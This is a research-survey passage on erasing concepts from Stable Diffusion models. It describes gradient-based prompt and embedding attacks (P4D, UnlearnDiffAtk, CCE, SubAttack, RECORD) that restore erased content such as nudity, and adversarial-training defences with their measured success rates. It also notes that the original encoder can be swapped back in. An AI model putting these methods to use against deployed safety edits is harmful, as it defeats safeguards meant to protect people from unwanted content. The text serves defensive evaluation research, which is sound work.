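In case B, the 5% rate is almost exactly what would be expected from the loss of quality, so there is no sign of recovery. In case C, part of the concept has come back, even though zebras fall from 6% to 2% and the model is nearly useless. The fall reflects lost quality rather than better erasure, since the quantised original can barely draw zebras either and the unlearned model has also lost the ability to draw horses. Loss of quality alone would have left only 0.6%.

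The calculation assumes that rounding reduces both models' ability by the same proportion. The rate for horses can be used to check this. In case A, rounding reduces it to 70/88, or 0.80, of its earlier value, close to the proportion for zebras in the original model. If the two proportions differed widely, a single figure for $R$ would be misleading.

Using the same seeds makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that in case A, quantisation adds a zebra in 250 of 1,000 image pairs and removes the zebra in 10. The net gain is 240 images, with a standard error of about 14 if the pairs are independent. The test should use a wide range of prompts, because many images from a few prompts would provide less information than the same number from many prompts.

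The test should also include attacks, because a model can fail to generate a zebra from a plain prompt at INT4 and still be easier to attack than at full precision. A white-box attack would need prompts optimised separately against each quantised model.

To find out why a concept returned, researchers could give all four models the same noisy latents and prompts and compare their guidance directly, before the images diverge. If rounding erased the edit, the unlearned model's guidance for "zebra" should move close to the original's at INT4. If rounding instead pushed the model out of a narrow region of weight space in which it had forgotten zebras, random weight errors of the same size should restore the concept about as often as quantisation does.

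## How prompts are optimised against an unlearned model's weights

Petsiuk and Saenko chose the prompts for concept arithmetic by hand. An attacker with the unlearned model's weights can instead use gradients to adjust a prompt automatically until the model's noise prediction resembles that of a model that can still generate the target. The weights stay fixed.

### The signal that guides the search

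Prompting4Debugging (P4D), which Chin and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the original model as its guide. Let $c$ be an ordinary prompt for the target, such as "a church", and $c'$ the adversarial prompt. As before, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the unlearned ones. P4D looks for

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c', t)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

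The original and unlearned models receive the same noisy latent, the original with the ordinary prompt and the unlearned model with the adversarial one. The search changes the adversarial prompt to reduce the difference between the two models' predictions. If unlearning left the model's prediction without a prompt unchanged, a perfect match would also restore the original guidance for "church".

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, showed that the attacker can do without the original model. (They are a different group from the one that tested quantised language models.) Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an image of the target and searches for the prompt that helps the unlearned model predict this noise best:

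$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c', t)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

This is the ordinary training loss, except that the prompt changes and the weights don't. The justification is that a diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. If a noisy picture of a church is easier to denoise with the prompt "church" than with "dog", the picture probably shows a church. Write $E(c)$ for the average squared error with prompt $c$. When all the prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the image belongs with $c'$ is approximately

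$$P(c' \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(c')}}{e^{-E(c')} + \sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{E(c')}\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}},$$

where the $c_j$ are the alternatives. With errors of 1.2 and 1.5 for two alternatives, lowering $E(c')$ from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the probability from 41% to 51%. Nothing else in the formula depends on $c'$, so the attacker can ignore the alternatives and simply lower $E(c')$. Zhang and colleagues reach this objective through an upper bound, which they show to be tight for two classes, but with a fixed list of alternatives no bound is needed.

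The UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D objectives are nearly the same. If the original model predicts the noise in church images as well as possible from the noisy latent and the prompt, the UnlearnDiffAtk loss, averaged over many such images, equals the P4D loss plus a constant that the adversarial prompt can't affect. UnlearnDiffAtk's use of a single target image makes the signal noisier but avoids running a second model. For both attacks, a low loss is only a proxy for success, because the finished picture also depends on the guidance scale and all the denoising steps.

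Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used the same denoising loss for their attack, CCE. Instead of looking for words, they add a new word to the model's vocabulary and learn the vector $v$ that represents it:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c(v), t)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

Here $c(v)$ is a prompt such as "a photo of a …" with the new word in the gap, and the noisy latents come from a few example pictures of the target. The technique, textual inversion, originally let users teach a model about something in their own photographs. CCE also works against methods that alter the sampler rather than the weights, but for these methods Pham and colleagues had to change the loss to account for the altered guidance.

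### Tokens and embeddings

CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unlike CCE, which can end at any point in the vector space, search methods that must end with real tokens have to choose among these vectors. The gradient gives the direction in which to move a vector, but almost no point in that direction belongs to a token, and the best token vector nearby may be much worse than the point the gradient indicated.

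Two later attacks also differ in whether they optimise embeddings or tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SubAttack, which learns several embeddings for one concept, in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), presents RECORD, which returns to optimising tokens and uses the same signal as P4D.

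| Attack | Signal | Result | Needed besides the unlearned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Original model's prediction | Tokens | Original model |
| RECORD | Original model's prediction | Tokens | Original model, images of the target |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise added to a target image | Tokens | An image of the target |
| CCE | Noise added to example images | One embedding | A few images of the target |
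| SubAttack | Noise added to example images | Several embeddings | Images of the target |

Tokens found on a downloaded copy of a model also work in a hosted service that uses the same model, provided the service splits text into the same tokens, but users cannot type an embedding into a prompt box. A high success rate for CCE is therefore less alarming than the same rate for UnlearnDiffAtk if a company offers only a prompt box, though the distinction hardly matters if anyone can download the model.

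It does matter for comparing the rates. An embedding attack searches a larger space at each position and can learn from several pictures, so it should succeed more often against the same edit. It can also be reused. CCE learns one vector and puts it into every prompt, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk starts a new search for each prompt. When Chen and colleagues ran both on 900 combinations of prompt and random seed, UnlearnDiffAtk took 907 seconds per image and CCE took 11, with its one-off training cost spread over all 900. (A learned vector may also carry information from the example pictures into the model, which a few typed words can hardly do.)

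### The first results

Zhang and colleagues attacked edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first checked that the original model could generate the target from their object prompts. The attack then added a few optimised tokens to the start of each prompt and left the prompt's seed and guidance scale unchanged. The selection below includes ESD, AC, UCE and Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which retrains the cross-attention layers.

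| Target and method | Prompts | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, ESD | 50 | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Church, FMN | 50 | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute, ESD | 50 | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Garbage truck, ESD | 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 50 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, AC | 50 | 12% | 68% | 77% |
| Van Gogh's style, UCE | 50 | 62% | 98% | 94% |
| Nudity, ESD | 142 | 20% | 70% | 76% |
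| Nudity, FMN | 142 | 88% | 98% | 98% |

Both attacks greatly raised the success rate for every edit that had worked on ordinary prompts. ESD held up best, though with large differences between objects. The table doesn't establish that UnlearnDiffAtk is stronger than P4D. On the church model the gap between them is two prompts out of 50, and the P4D figures come from its competitors' own runs. UnlearnDiffAtk was clearly cheaper, at 31 minutes per object prompt against 44. (The 77% for AC must be a slip or a different kind of average, because one result for each of 50 prompts can only give an even percentage.)

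The source of the target image made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues took it from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the attack's success rate on the church model stayed at 60%.

Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods with CCE. For objects, they generated 500 images per class and counted how often a standard classifier's top prediction was the erased class. The arrows show the change from prompts that name the concept to prompts that use the learned word.

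| Erased class | Original model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% → 87.4% | 10.0% → 82.2% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0% → 81.6% | 0.4% → 99.4% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0% → 28.6% | 0.2% → 18.6% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2% → 6.2% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Average of ten | 77.9% | 0.2% → 60.1% | 2.9% → 59.4% |

ESD's 6.2% for the cassette player is an almost complete recovery, because the original model reaches only 6.4%. CCE did partly fail on the golf ball, where neither edited model got back to a third of the original rate. The edits may have removed more of the golf ball than of the church, or this search may just not have found a good vector.

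Pham and colleagues asked 50 people to rate, from one to five, how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's real works. The average rating across the erasure methods rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.85 with the learned word. In the nudity test, adding the learned word to every prompt raised the average number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model. But the original model received only the ordinary prompts, without the learned word, so this doesn't show that the edited models had become more prone to nudity than the original.

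### Several embeddings for one concept

CCE finds one vector that brings the church back. SubAttack tests whether there are others. Chen and colleagues build each attack embedding as a weighted sum of the vectors already in the vocabulary, with no negative weights:

$$v_{\text{att}} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

After learning the first embedding, the attack removes its direction from every vector in the vocabulary and learns a second embedding from what remains. If the first were (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space, a vocabulary vector (3, 2) would become (0, 2), so the second embedding would have to point along the other axis. The attack repeats this until it has five embeddings, all at right angles to one another.

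The weights make the result partly readable. For the church, the heaviest words include religious names and buildings, even the Scots word for a church. In models where a plain request still often worked, the word "church" itself was prominent. This suggests that some edits mainly weaken the link to the concept's name and leave related words connected to it. (Chen and colleagues also use these directions for a defence that removes them from the vocabulary.)

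The church test used 900 combinations of prompt and seed, all of which produce a church in the original model. SPM, in the last row, is another erasure method. The two right-hand columns are for embeddings learned on the ESD model and applied to the other models without further training.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | SubAttack | CCE from ESD | SubAttack from ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
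| ESD | 9.3% | 51.7% | 82.0% | 91.3% | – | – |
| FMN | 51.6% | 35.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 92.9% |
| UCE | 6.6% | 61.7% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| SPM | 43.8% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 92.8% | 92.0% |

SubAttack has the highest success rate, or ties for it, on all four models, but it gets five attempts per image and succeeds if any of the five embeddings produces a church, while CCE gets one attempt. If the attempts were independent, embeddings that each worked 39% of the time would together reach 91%. Attempts with the same prompt and seed are surely not independent, so the true rate per embedding is probably higher than 39%. Still, the comparison doesn't show that a single SubAttack embedding beats CCE's.

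SubAttack's embeddings from the ESD model worked on the other three about as well as embeddings learned on those models, and on SPM they worked better. Adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk transferred much less reliably. Those from ESD produced a church only 6% of the time on FMN, compared with 52% for the plain prompts. SubAttack's embeddings also worked in the original model, where those from the ESD church model succeeded 87% of the time. However, all these models started as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and share its unedited text encoder, so the table gives no reason to expect the same transfer to a model with a different encoder.

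### The tenfold claim

RECORD starts from random tokens and improves them one at a time, using gradients to shortlist replacements. It keeps a replacement only if it lowers the loss on a fixed set of noisy images. Beerens and colleagues report that RECORD's prompts beat the state of the art "by 10x on attack success rate".

Beerens and colleagues ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as baselines for RECORD. On the ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, RECORD comes close to the claimed tenfold gain, with a success rate of 64.0% against 6.6% for P4D and 5.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Across the 30 combinations of erased concept and unlearning method in their tables, the median ratio of RECORD's rate to the better rival's is about 2.3. The ratio reaches ten in only two combinations, both on a model trained to resist adversarial prompts, and RECORD does worse than a rival in three.

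Some of the large ratios also come from unusually weak baselines. On the ESD church model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 4.8% of the time in this test, while a plain request for a church succeeds 20.2% of the time. Beerens and colleagues gave each method 64 tokens to optimise, for fairness, but UnlearnDiffAtk was designed to add three to five tokens to an otherwise unchanged prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested additions of up to nine tokens, far fewer than 64, and found that the success rate fluctuated without a clear gain.

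RECORD produced churches in 75.2% of attempts on the ESD model and 71.4% on the SalUn model, where plain requests succeeded 4.4% of the time. It mostly failed against some other edits. On the model edited with ScissorHands, another erasure method, it produced churches in 8.6% of attempts and garbage trucks in 1.0%, while plain requests for a garbage truck succeeded 9.2% of the time.

### Why edits that pass ordinary tests still have gaps

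Prompt optimisation, like concept arithmetic, exploits the fact that an erasure method trains on only a few prompts. Pham and colleagues compare the result to input filtering, because the edited model treats certain inputs differently but can still draw the concept. The edit lowers $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of a church picture $x$ given a prompt $y$, for the few prompts $y$ used in training. To remove churches altogether, it would have to lower $P(x)$, the average over all prompts, which nobody can compute in practice.

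Ordinary tests also try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and report an average result, but an attacker needs just one prompt that works. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 three-token prefixes gets around an edit. A test with 50 random prefixes would find none of them 99.5% of the time. But there are about 120 trillion possible three-token prefixes, so about 12 billion would work, and gradients help the attacker find one.

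On some edited models, prompts that recover the erased concept may not be rare. Zhang and colleagues tried random text against the ESD nudity model, with as many tries per prompt as the optimised attacks had steps. Of the 142 prompts, 29 succeeded without any attack, 82 with random text, 99 with P4D and 108 with UnlearnDiffAtk. Random text, which needs no gradients, therefore added 53 successes, about two-thirds of the 79 that UnlearnDiffAtk added.

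Petsiuk and Saenko hold that optimised prompts, unlike concept arithmetic, exploit gaps close to the target. UnlearnDiffAtk partly fits this view, because most of its prompt remains an ordinary request for the target. Under their decay law, the edit should still affect such a prompt at full strength. Since the attack works anyway, either a few added tokens move the embedding farther than the text suggests, or the degree of modification $\lambda$ has gaps near the target and doesn't fall smoothly.

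RECORD fits this view less well, since it starts from random tokens and nothing keeps it near the target. Beerens and colleagues also optimised embeddings from many random starting points and report that an adversarial embedding exists near any of them. If that holds generally, the gaps occur throughout the embedding space. A more reliable difference is that concept arithmetic relies on guidance that adds up across several prompts, while an optimised attack needs one input that works, anywhere in the space. An edit could in principle stop concept arithmetic without stopping an optimised attack.

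### What a success rate includes

Four groups have attacked a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased churches:

| Test | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14% | 56% | 60% | – | – |
| Pham and colleagues | 0.8% | – | – | 87.4% | – |
| Beerens and colleagues | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | – | RECORD: 75.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 9.3% | – | 51.7% | 82.0% | SubAttack: 91.3% |

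UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate ranges from under 5% to 60% against nominally the same edit. Even without an attack, the rate varies from 0.8% to 20.2%, and Gandikota and colleagues had measured 54% for their own church model. The prompts, the detectors and probably the edited weights all differ, so comparing figures within a column gives only weak evidence of whether attacks have improved.

The groups also calculate the ASR differently. Zhang and colleagues add the share of prompts that succeed without an attack to the share that succeed only with one, so their attacked rate can never be lower than the plain rate. In the other two tests of UnlearnDiffAtk, the attacked rate is sometimes lower. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 98% for the FMN nudity model, but 88% of the prompts succeeded without an attack. The attack succeeded with 14 of the remaining 17 prompts. For the ESD church model,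 it succeeded with 23 of the 43 prompts that had failed without it.

Detection rules can change the result just as much. When Zhang and colleagues also counted an image as a success if Van Gogh's style was among the classifier's top three predictions, the rate for UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD rose from 32% to 76%. Beerens and colleagues used a diffusion model as the detector for every concept. For objects, it assigns one of about 50 names or an empty label, so a vague building might count as a church because no other name fits better.

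Detector errors also accumulate with the number of attempts. If the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless images, and one flagged image among $n$ attempts is enough, the chance of a false success is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 5%, that comes to 23% for five attempts and 87% for 40. Judging by the earlier comparison with human labels, NudeNet's false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Part of the gain from random text, and from any attack that stops at the first flagged image, may therefore come from false alarms. Giving the original prompt the same number of attempts with new seeds would provide a baseline. Zhang and colleagues tried new seeds on the ESD nudity model, but the 14% they report is the average success rate per attempt, so it can't be compared with the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

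A low success rate can mean that no working prompt exists, or that the attacker stopped too soon, used an unsuitable loss or started the search in a bad place. When one attack succeeds 4.8% of the time and another 75.2% on the same edited model, the lower rate is more a result of the weaker attack than of the edit. Even the highest rate found so far is only a lower limit, because a better search might succeed more often.

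### Replaying prompts on another model

Some researchers avoid a new search by reusing adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues took prompts they had optimised against a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 unlearned with ESD and tested them on unedited models. The prompts succeeded 90% of the time on version 1.4 but only 42% on version 2.0. The drop reflects both poor transfer and version 2.0's filtered training data.

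A test from October 2026 shows how misleading such reuse can be. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, took UnlearnDiffAtk prompts made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran them on SDXL-Turbo, a larger model that draws a picture in one to four steps. They compared their own erasure method, ConceptACP, with four others. These are the shares of images with a church, at four steps:

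| Model | Plain prompts | Replayed adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL-Turbo | 99.2% | 44.3% |
| ESD | 96.4% | 45.5% |
| UCE | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| SAEUron | 80.0% | 35.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 78.4% | 15.9% |
| ConceptACP | 29.6% | 15.9% |

The plain and adversarial prompts come from different sets, so the columns aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The original model, with nothing erased, draws a church for fewer than half of the adversarial prompts, which is less often than for the plain ones. UCE still draws a church for 93% of plain prompts, though its 27.3% on adversarial prompts makes it look fairly resistant.

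Across four concepts, the original model averages 31.1% on the replayed prompts, ConceptACP 12.9% and ConceptPrune 8.3%. Both edited models score below the original on the same prompts, so they do suppress something. But this isn't a white-box test of SDXL-Turbo, because nobody used its weights to make the prompts. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts transfer poorly and call for adversarial tests made for SDXL-Turbo itself. Until someone runs a new prompt search against the edited weights, we won't know how easily an attacker with those weights could make the model generate churches again.

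## Erasure methods trained to resist adversarial prompts

A developer can search for adversarial prompts during training and erase the concept for those prompts too. This method, adversarial training, comes from research on image classifiers, where a network learns from images altered to fool it.

### Searching for attacks during training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the task as two nested problems. With $c$ for the target concept and $c'$ for a candidate adversarial prompt, they are

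$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \text{ near } c}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c').$$

The inner step holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the prompt that best revives the concept. The outer step then holds that prompt fixed and changes the weights so that the prompt no longer revives the concept. The two steps alternate because each change to the weights changes which prompts work best.

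Suppose two prompts can still make a model generate churches after that concept was erased, with attack losses of 0.2 and 0.3, where lower is better for the attacker. The inner search finds the first prompt, and the outer step updates the model to raise that prompt's loss to 0.9. The second prompt is now the best attack, so the next round targets it. If the search always found the best attack, training could continue until none worked. In practice, the search runs at every training step, so developers keep it short, and the model only learns to resist prompts that a short search can find.

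### AdvUnlearn

For their method, AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues took the inner objective from P4D and the outer one from ESD. Simply combining the two spoiled unrelated images, so they added a second term to the outer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, r, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, r, t)\|_2^2\right].$$

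Here $r$ is one of 243 harmless prompts, each asking for a photo of an everyday thing. A language model had removed any prompts related to the target. The term penalises differences between the edited and original models' predictions on these prompts, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

The table shows what each choice did when they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The ASR is for UnlearnDiffAtk.

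| Training | Part edited | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Noise-prediction network | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | Noise-prediction network | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| The same, with harmless prompts | Noise-prediction network | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Training on adversarial prompts lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 30 percentage points but made the images much worse. Protecting image quality brought the FID back down but raised the ASR by 21 points. Only moving the edit to the text encoder improved the balance between robustness and image quality.

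They tried this for several reasons. The encoder has fewer weights than the noise-prediction network, so training converges faster, and earlier research had found that it controls much of an image's content. Every prompt also passes through the encoder, so changing it affects all the cross-attention layers at once. But targeting the encoder isn't enough by itself. ESD on the text encoder reached a very low ASR by wrecking the model, and SLUG's developers found that its edit to the encoder often fails against optimised prompts.

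AdvUnlearn did better on objects and styles than on nudity. When erasing the church concept, it had an attack success rate of 6% and an FID of 18.06, compared with 60% and 20.95 for ESD. ScissorHands also reached 6%, but its FID was 68.02. Editing only the encoder's first layer was enough to erase objects and styles, but erasing nudity required editing many layers. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.311 to 0.305 after erasing the church and to 0.290 after erasing nudity.

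How much do these rates say about other attacks? Seven of the nine people who developed AdvUnlearn had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk, their main test. They call it an unseen attack because its objective differs from the one in training. Yet the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk objectives are nearly equivalent, and UnlearnDiffAtk adds tokens to the start of a prompt, much as AdvUnlearn's inner search adds an embedding there. So the test is close to what the model was trained to resist. The embedding attack CCE is further away, and it succeeded much more often:

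| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Nudity | 21.1% | 39.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to CCE's larger search space and its ability to represent things the model has never seen.

An edited text encoder is also easy to move between models. Without further training, AdvUnlearn's encoder cut the ASR of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 95.7% to 16.2%. It helped less on two customised models, DreamShaper (90.1% to 61.3%) and Protogen (83.1% to 43.0%). However, the noise-prediction network is unchanged, so anyone who has the files can put the original CLIP encoder back and recover the original model exactly, without an adversarial prompt. AdvUnlearn can therefore protect a hosted service, but not an open model whose users are willing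 to swap the encoder.

### RACE, Receler and AEGIS

AdvUnlearn's inner search is slow. Replacing the full search with a single gradient step cut each training iteration from 79 seconds to 12, but raised the ASR for nudity from 21.1% to 28.9%. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) found that they could revive a concept in an ESD model by optimising against one timestep instead of the whole denoising process. Their method, RACE, therefore saves time by searching for a small change $\delta$ to the concept's text embedding $c$ that works at one timestep. The outer step then applies the ESD loss to $c + \delta$ in place of $c$.

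RACE limits the size of $\delta$, so it clears a small neighbourhood around the concept's embedding. It edits the noise-prediction network and has no separate term to protect other images. These are some of the results, again with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD → RACE | FID, ESD → RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
| Church | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
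| Parachute | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 |
| Nudity | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |

Erasure also damaged images of other objects. After the parachute was erased, a classifier recognised other classes in 41% of images, compared with 57% for ESD. Kim and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept's neighbourhood also changes the concepts that overlap with it. For nudity, they tried to shift the trade-off between image quality and robustness in both directions. Penalising changes to the weights improved the FID only from 25.16 to 24.42, while the ASR rose from 47% to 62%. Also erasing three related words left the ASR at 46% and worsened the FID to 30.97.

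*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small network, the eraser, inserted after each cross-attention layer. These additions amount to 0.37% of the noise-prediction network's size. The inner search learns extra embeddings that follow the concept's name in the prompt, and the outer step trains the eraser to cancel their effect. To protect the rest of the picture, the method uses the attention maps to locate where the concept is forming and penalises the eraser for any output elsewhere.

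The Receler paper measures what each part of the method contributes on ten everyday classes, such as cars and horses, using paraphrased prompts that need not name the object. A detector still found the erased class in 34.9% of images with the eraser alone, 20.9% after adversarial training, and 17.6% after also penalising the eraser's output outside the object's region. Recognition of the other classes was 77.4%, 76.2% and 82.1% respectively. Protecting unrelated content didn't weaken erasure here, whereas it did in AdvUnlearn's noise-prediction network. Receler still drew a car for 62% of the paraphrased car prompts, well above the average for all classes, although nobody had optimised those prompts against it.

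Against P4D, Receler's ASR averaged 13.7% on the ten classes and was 31.2% on nudity, compared with 48.1% and 54.3% for ESD. As with AdvUnlearn, the attack used in training resembles the one used in testing, because Receler's inner search, like P4D, tries to match the original model's noise prediction. Receler's erasers are separate modules, so a user with the files can delete them.

In *AEGIS*, Li et al. (2026) argue that mapping one prompt to one fixed safe target leaves remnants of the wider class that an attacker can exploit. They instead optimise a target that approximates the semantic centre of the class, and use it to push the model's predictions away from the concept for both the training prompt and related variants.

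AEGIS also does without a set of harmless prompts. When the update that preserves other images conflicts with the update that erases the concept, it removes only the conflicting part. If $e$ is the erasing direction and $p$ the preserving one, a standard way to do this is

$$p' = p - \frac{p \cdot e}{\|e\|^2}\, e \quad \text{whenever } p \cdot e < 0.$$

With $e = (1, 0)$ and $p = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the preserving update becomes $(0, 0.8)$, which no longer undoes the erasure but keeps the update's other effects. Li et al. report markedly lower attack success rates than earlier methods, with FID and CLIP scores as good or better. As with AdvUnlearn, judging those rates also requires tests with attacks other than the one used in training.

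### Different attacks give different rankings

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using both new runs and published figures. The defences included STEREO, which trains against embeddings found with CCE, and the paper's own method, S-GRACE.

| Method | Church: UnlearnDiffAtk | Church: FID | Church: CLIP | Nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity: CCE |
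|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 | 100% | – |
| ESD | 68% | 13.22 | 30.30 | 80% | – |
| RACE | 38% | 19.03 | 29.61 | 47% | 71.1% |
| Receler | 6% | 15.65 | 30.74 | 42.3% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 14.94 | 30.82 | 21.1% | 57.8% |
| S-GRACE | 4% | 15.97 | 30.26 | 12.7% | 59.9% |
| STEREO | – | – | – | 31.0% | 5.6% |

On nudity, S-GRACE appears most resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk, and STEREO to CCE. STEREO's 5.6% under CCE understates its vulnerability to embedding attacks, because UnlearnDiffAtk finds working prompts for 31% of the same test set. Every text prompt is also a list of embeddings, so an embedding attack that can change as many positions in each prompt could do at least as well. STEREO has learned to resist the kind of single, reusable vector that CCE produces.

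AdvUnlearn's 57.8% under CCE is well above the 39.4% its developers measured. Two properly conducted runs can differ because CCE's result depends on the example pictures and on how well the search goes. The higher figure is the better guide to how vulnerable the model is.

The FID figures for the original model also differ, with Zhang and colleagues giving 16.70 and Yin and colleagues 14.05. This is probably because they used 10,000 and 30,000 images respectively, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. Only differences within one paper are meaningful, and even these can mislead. ESD's FID of 13.22 after erasing the church is better than the original model's, and Yin and colleagues give the same FID and CLIP score for ESD after erasing tench. Two separately edited models are unlikely to match to the last digit on both measures, so at least one pair of scores is probably a copying error.

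Yin and colleagues also show that the robustness of these methods depends heavily on the inner search. Diffusion losses are noisy because each evaluation uses a random timestep and random noise. AdvUnlearn draws a new sample at each step of its search, while RACE uses one sample throughout. On partly erased models, embeddings found with 100 samples produced images with an average CLIP score of 26.22 for the target, compared with 24.97 for ten samples and 23.79 for one. S-GRACE uses one sample and adds a term that keeps the adversarial embedding's meaning close to the target's, which raises the average to 24.73. Without this term, S-GRACE's ASR on nudity rose from 12.7% to 73.9%, little better than ESD's.

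Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE edits the text encoder, but its outer step compares text features without running the noise-prediction network. Erasing a concept takes about 4 minutes, compared with 72 for RACE, 90 for Receler and 1,170 (nearly 20 hours) for AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE can therefore be retrained quickly when a new attack appears, but it doesn't resist CCE any better than AdvUnlearn.

Its ablation shows an extreme case of a model resisting attacks because its image quality is poor. When Yin and colleagues removed either of the terms that limit the damage, the ASR dropped to 0%, but the FID rose to about 90 and the CLIP score fell to about 16.

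### TRuST's choice of weights

TRuST reports the lowest attack success rates of the weight-editing methods here, but its objective doesn't include a search for adversarial prompts. Each time it reselects the weights to edit, it takes only the key, query and value weights whose gradient for the concept's CLIP score is more than two standard deviations above the average. When Mansi and colleagues made SalUn reselect its weights at each step too, it needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and did less harm to other concepts, though the extra calculation tripled the training time. This comparison covers speed and side effects, not how much repeated selection adds to resistance.

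The main robustness test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with nudity erased. The attacks Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prepare their prompts without access to the edited model, unlike P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. MACE is a method for erasing many concepts at once.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Change in FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.7% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 0 | 31.3 |
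| ESD | 76.1% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% | 1.47 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 43.0% | 66.7% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 1.28 | 30.2 |
| SalUn | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 27.31 | 26.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 2.06 | 28.6 |
| MACE | 17.6% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 37.7% | 0.09 | 29.4 |
| TRuST (CSR) | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 0.03 | 30.4 |
| TRuST (CIP) | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.02 | 31.0 |

Taken at face value, TRuST's results show that it nearly avoids the trade-off between resistance and image quality. Its attack success rates are far below AdvUnlearn's, and its FID and CLIP score are close to the original model's.

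But the rows may not come from the same test. AdvUnlearn's 21.1% matches its developers' figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for version 1.5 they report 16.2%. Mansi and colleagues may have copied the published number or got the same result in their own run. For 13 of the 14 rival methods in the full comparison, the UnlearnDiffAtk rate also equals a whole number of successes out of 142, the number of nudity prompts in UnlearnDiffAtk's own test, but TRuST's rates of 1.18% and 1.75% don't. TRuST's models seem to have been tested on a different set of prompts or with a different number of attempts, which could partly explain the gap to its rivals. The CIP variant's ASR was also about four times as high in the precision test.

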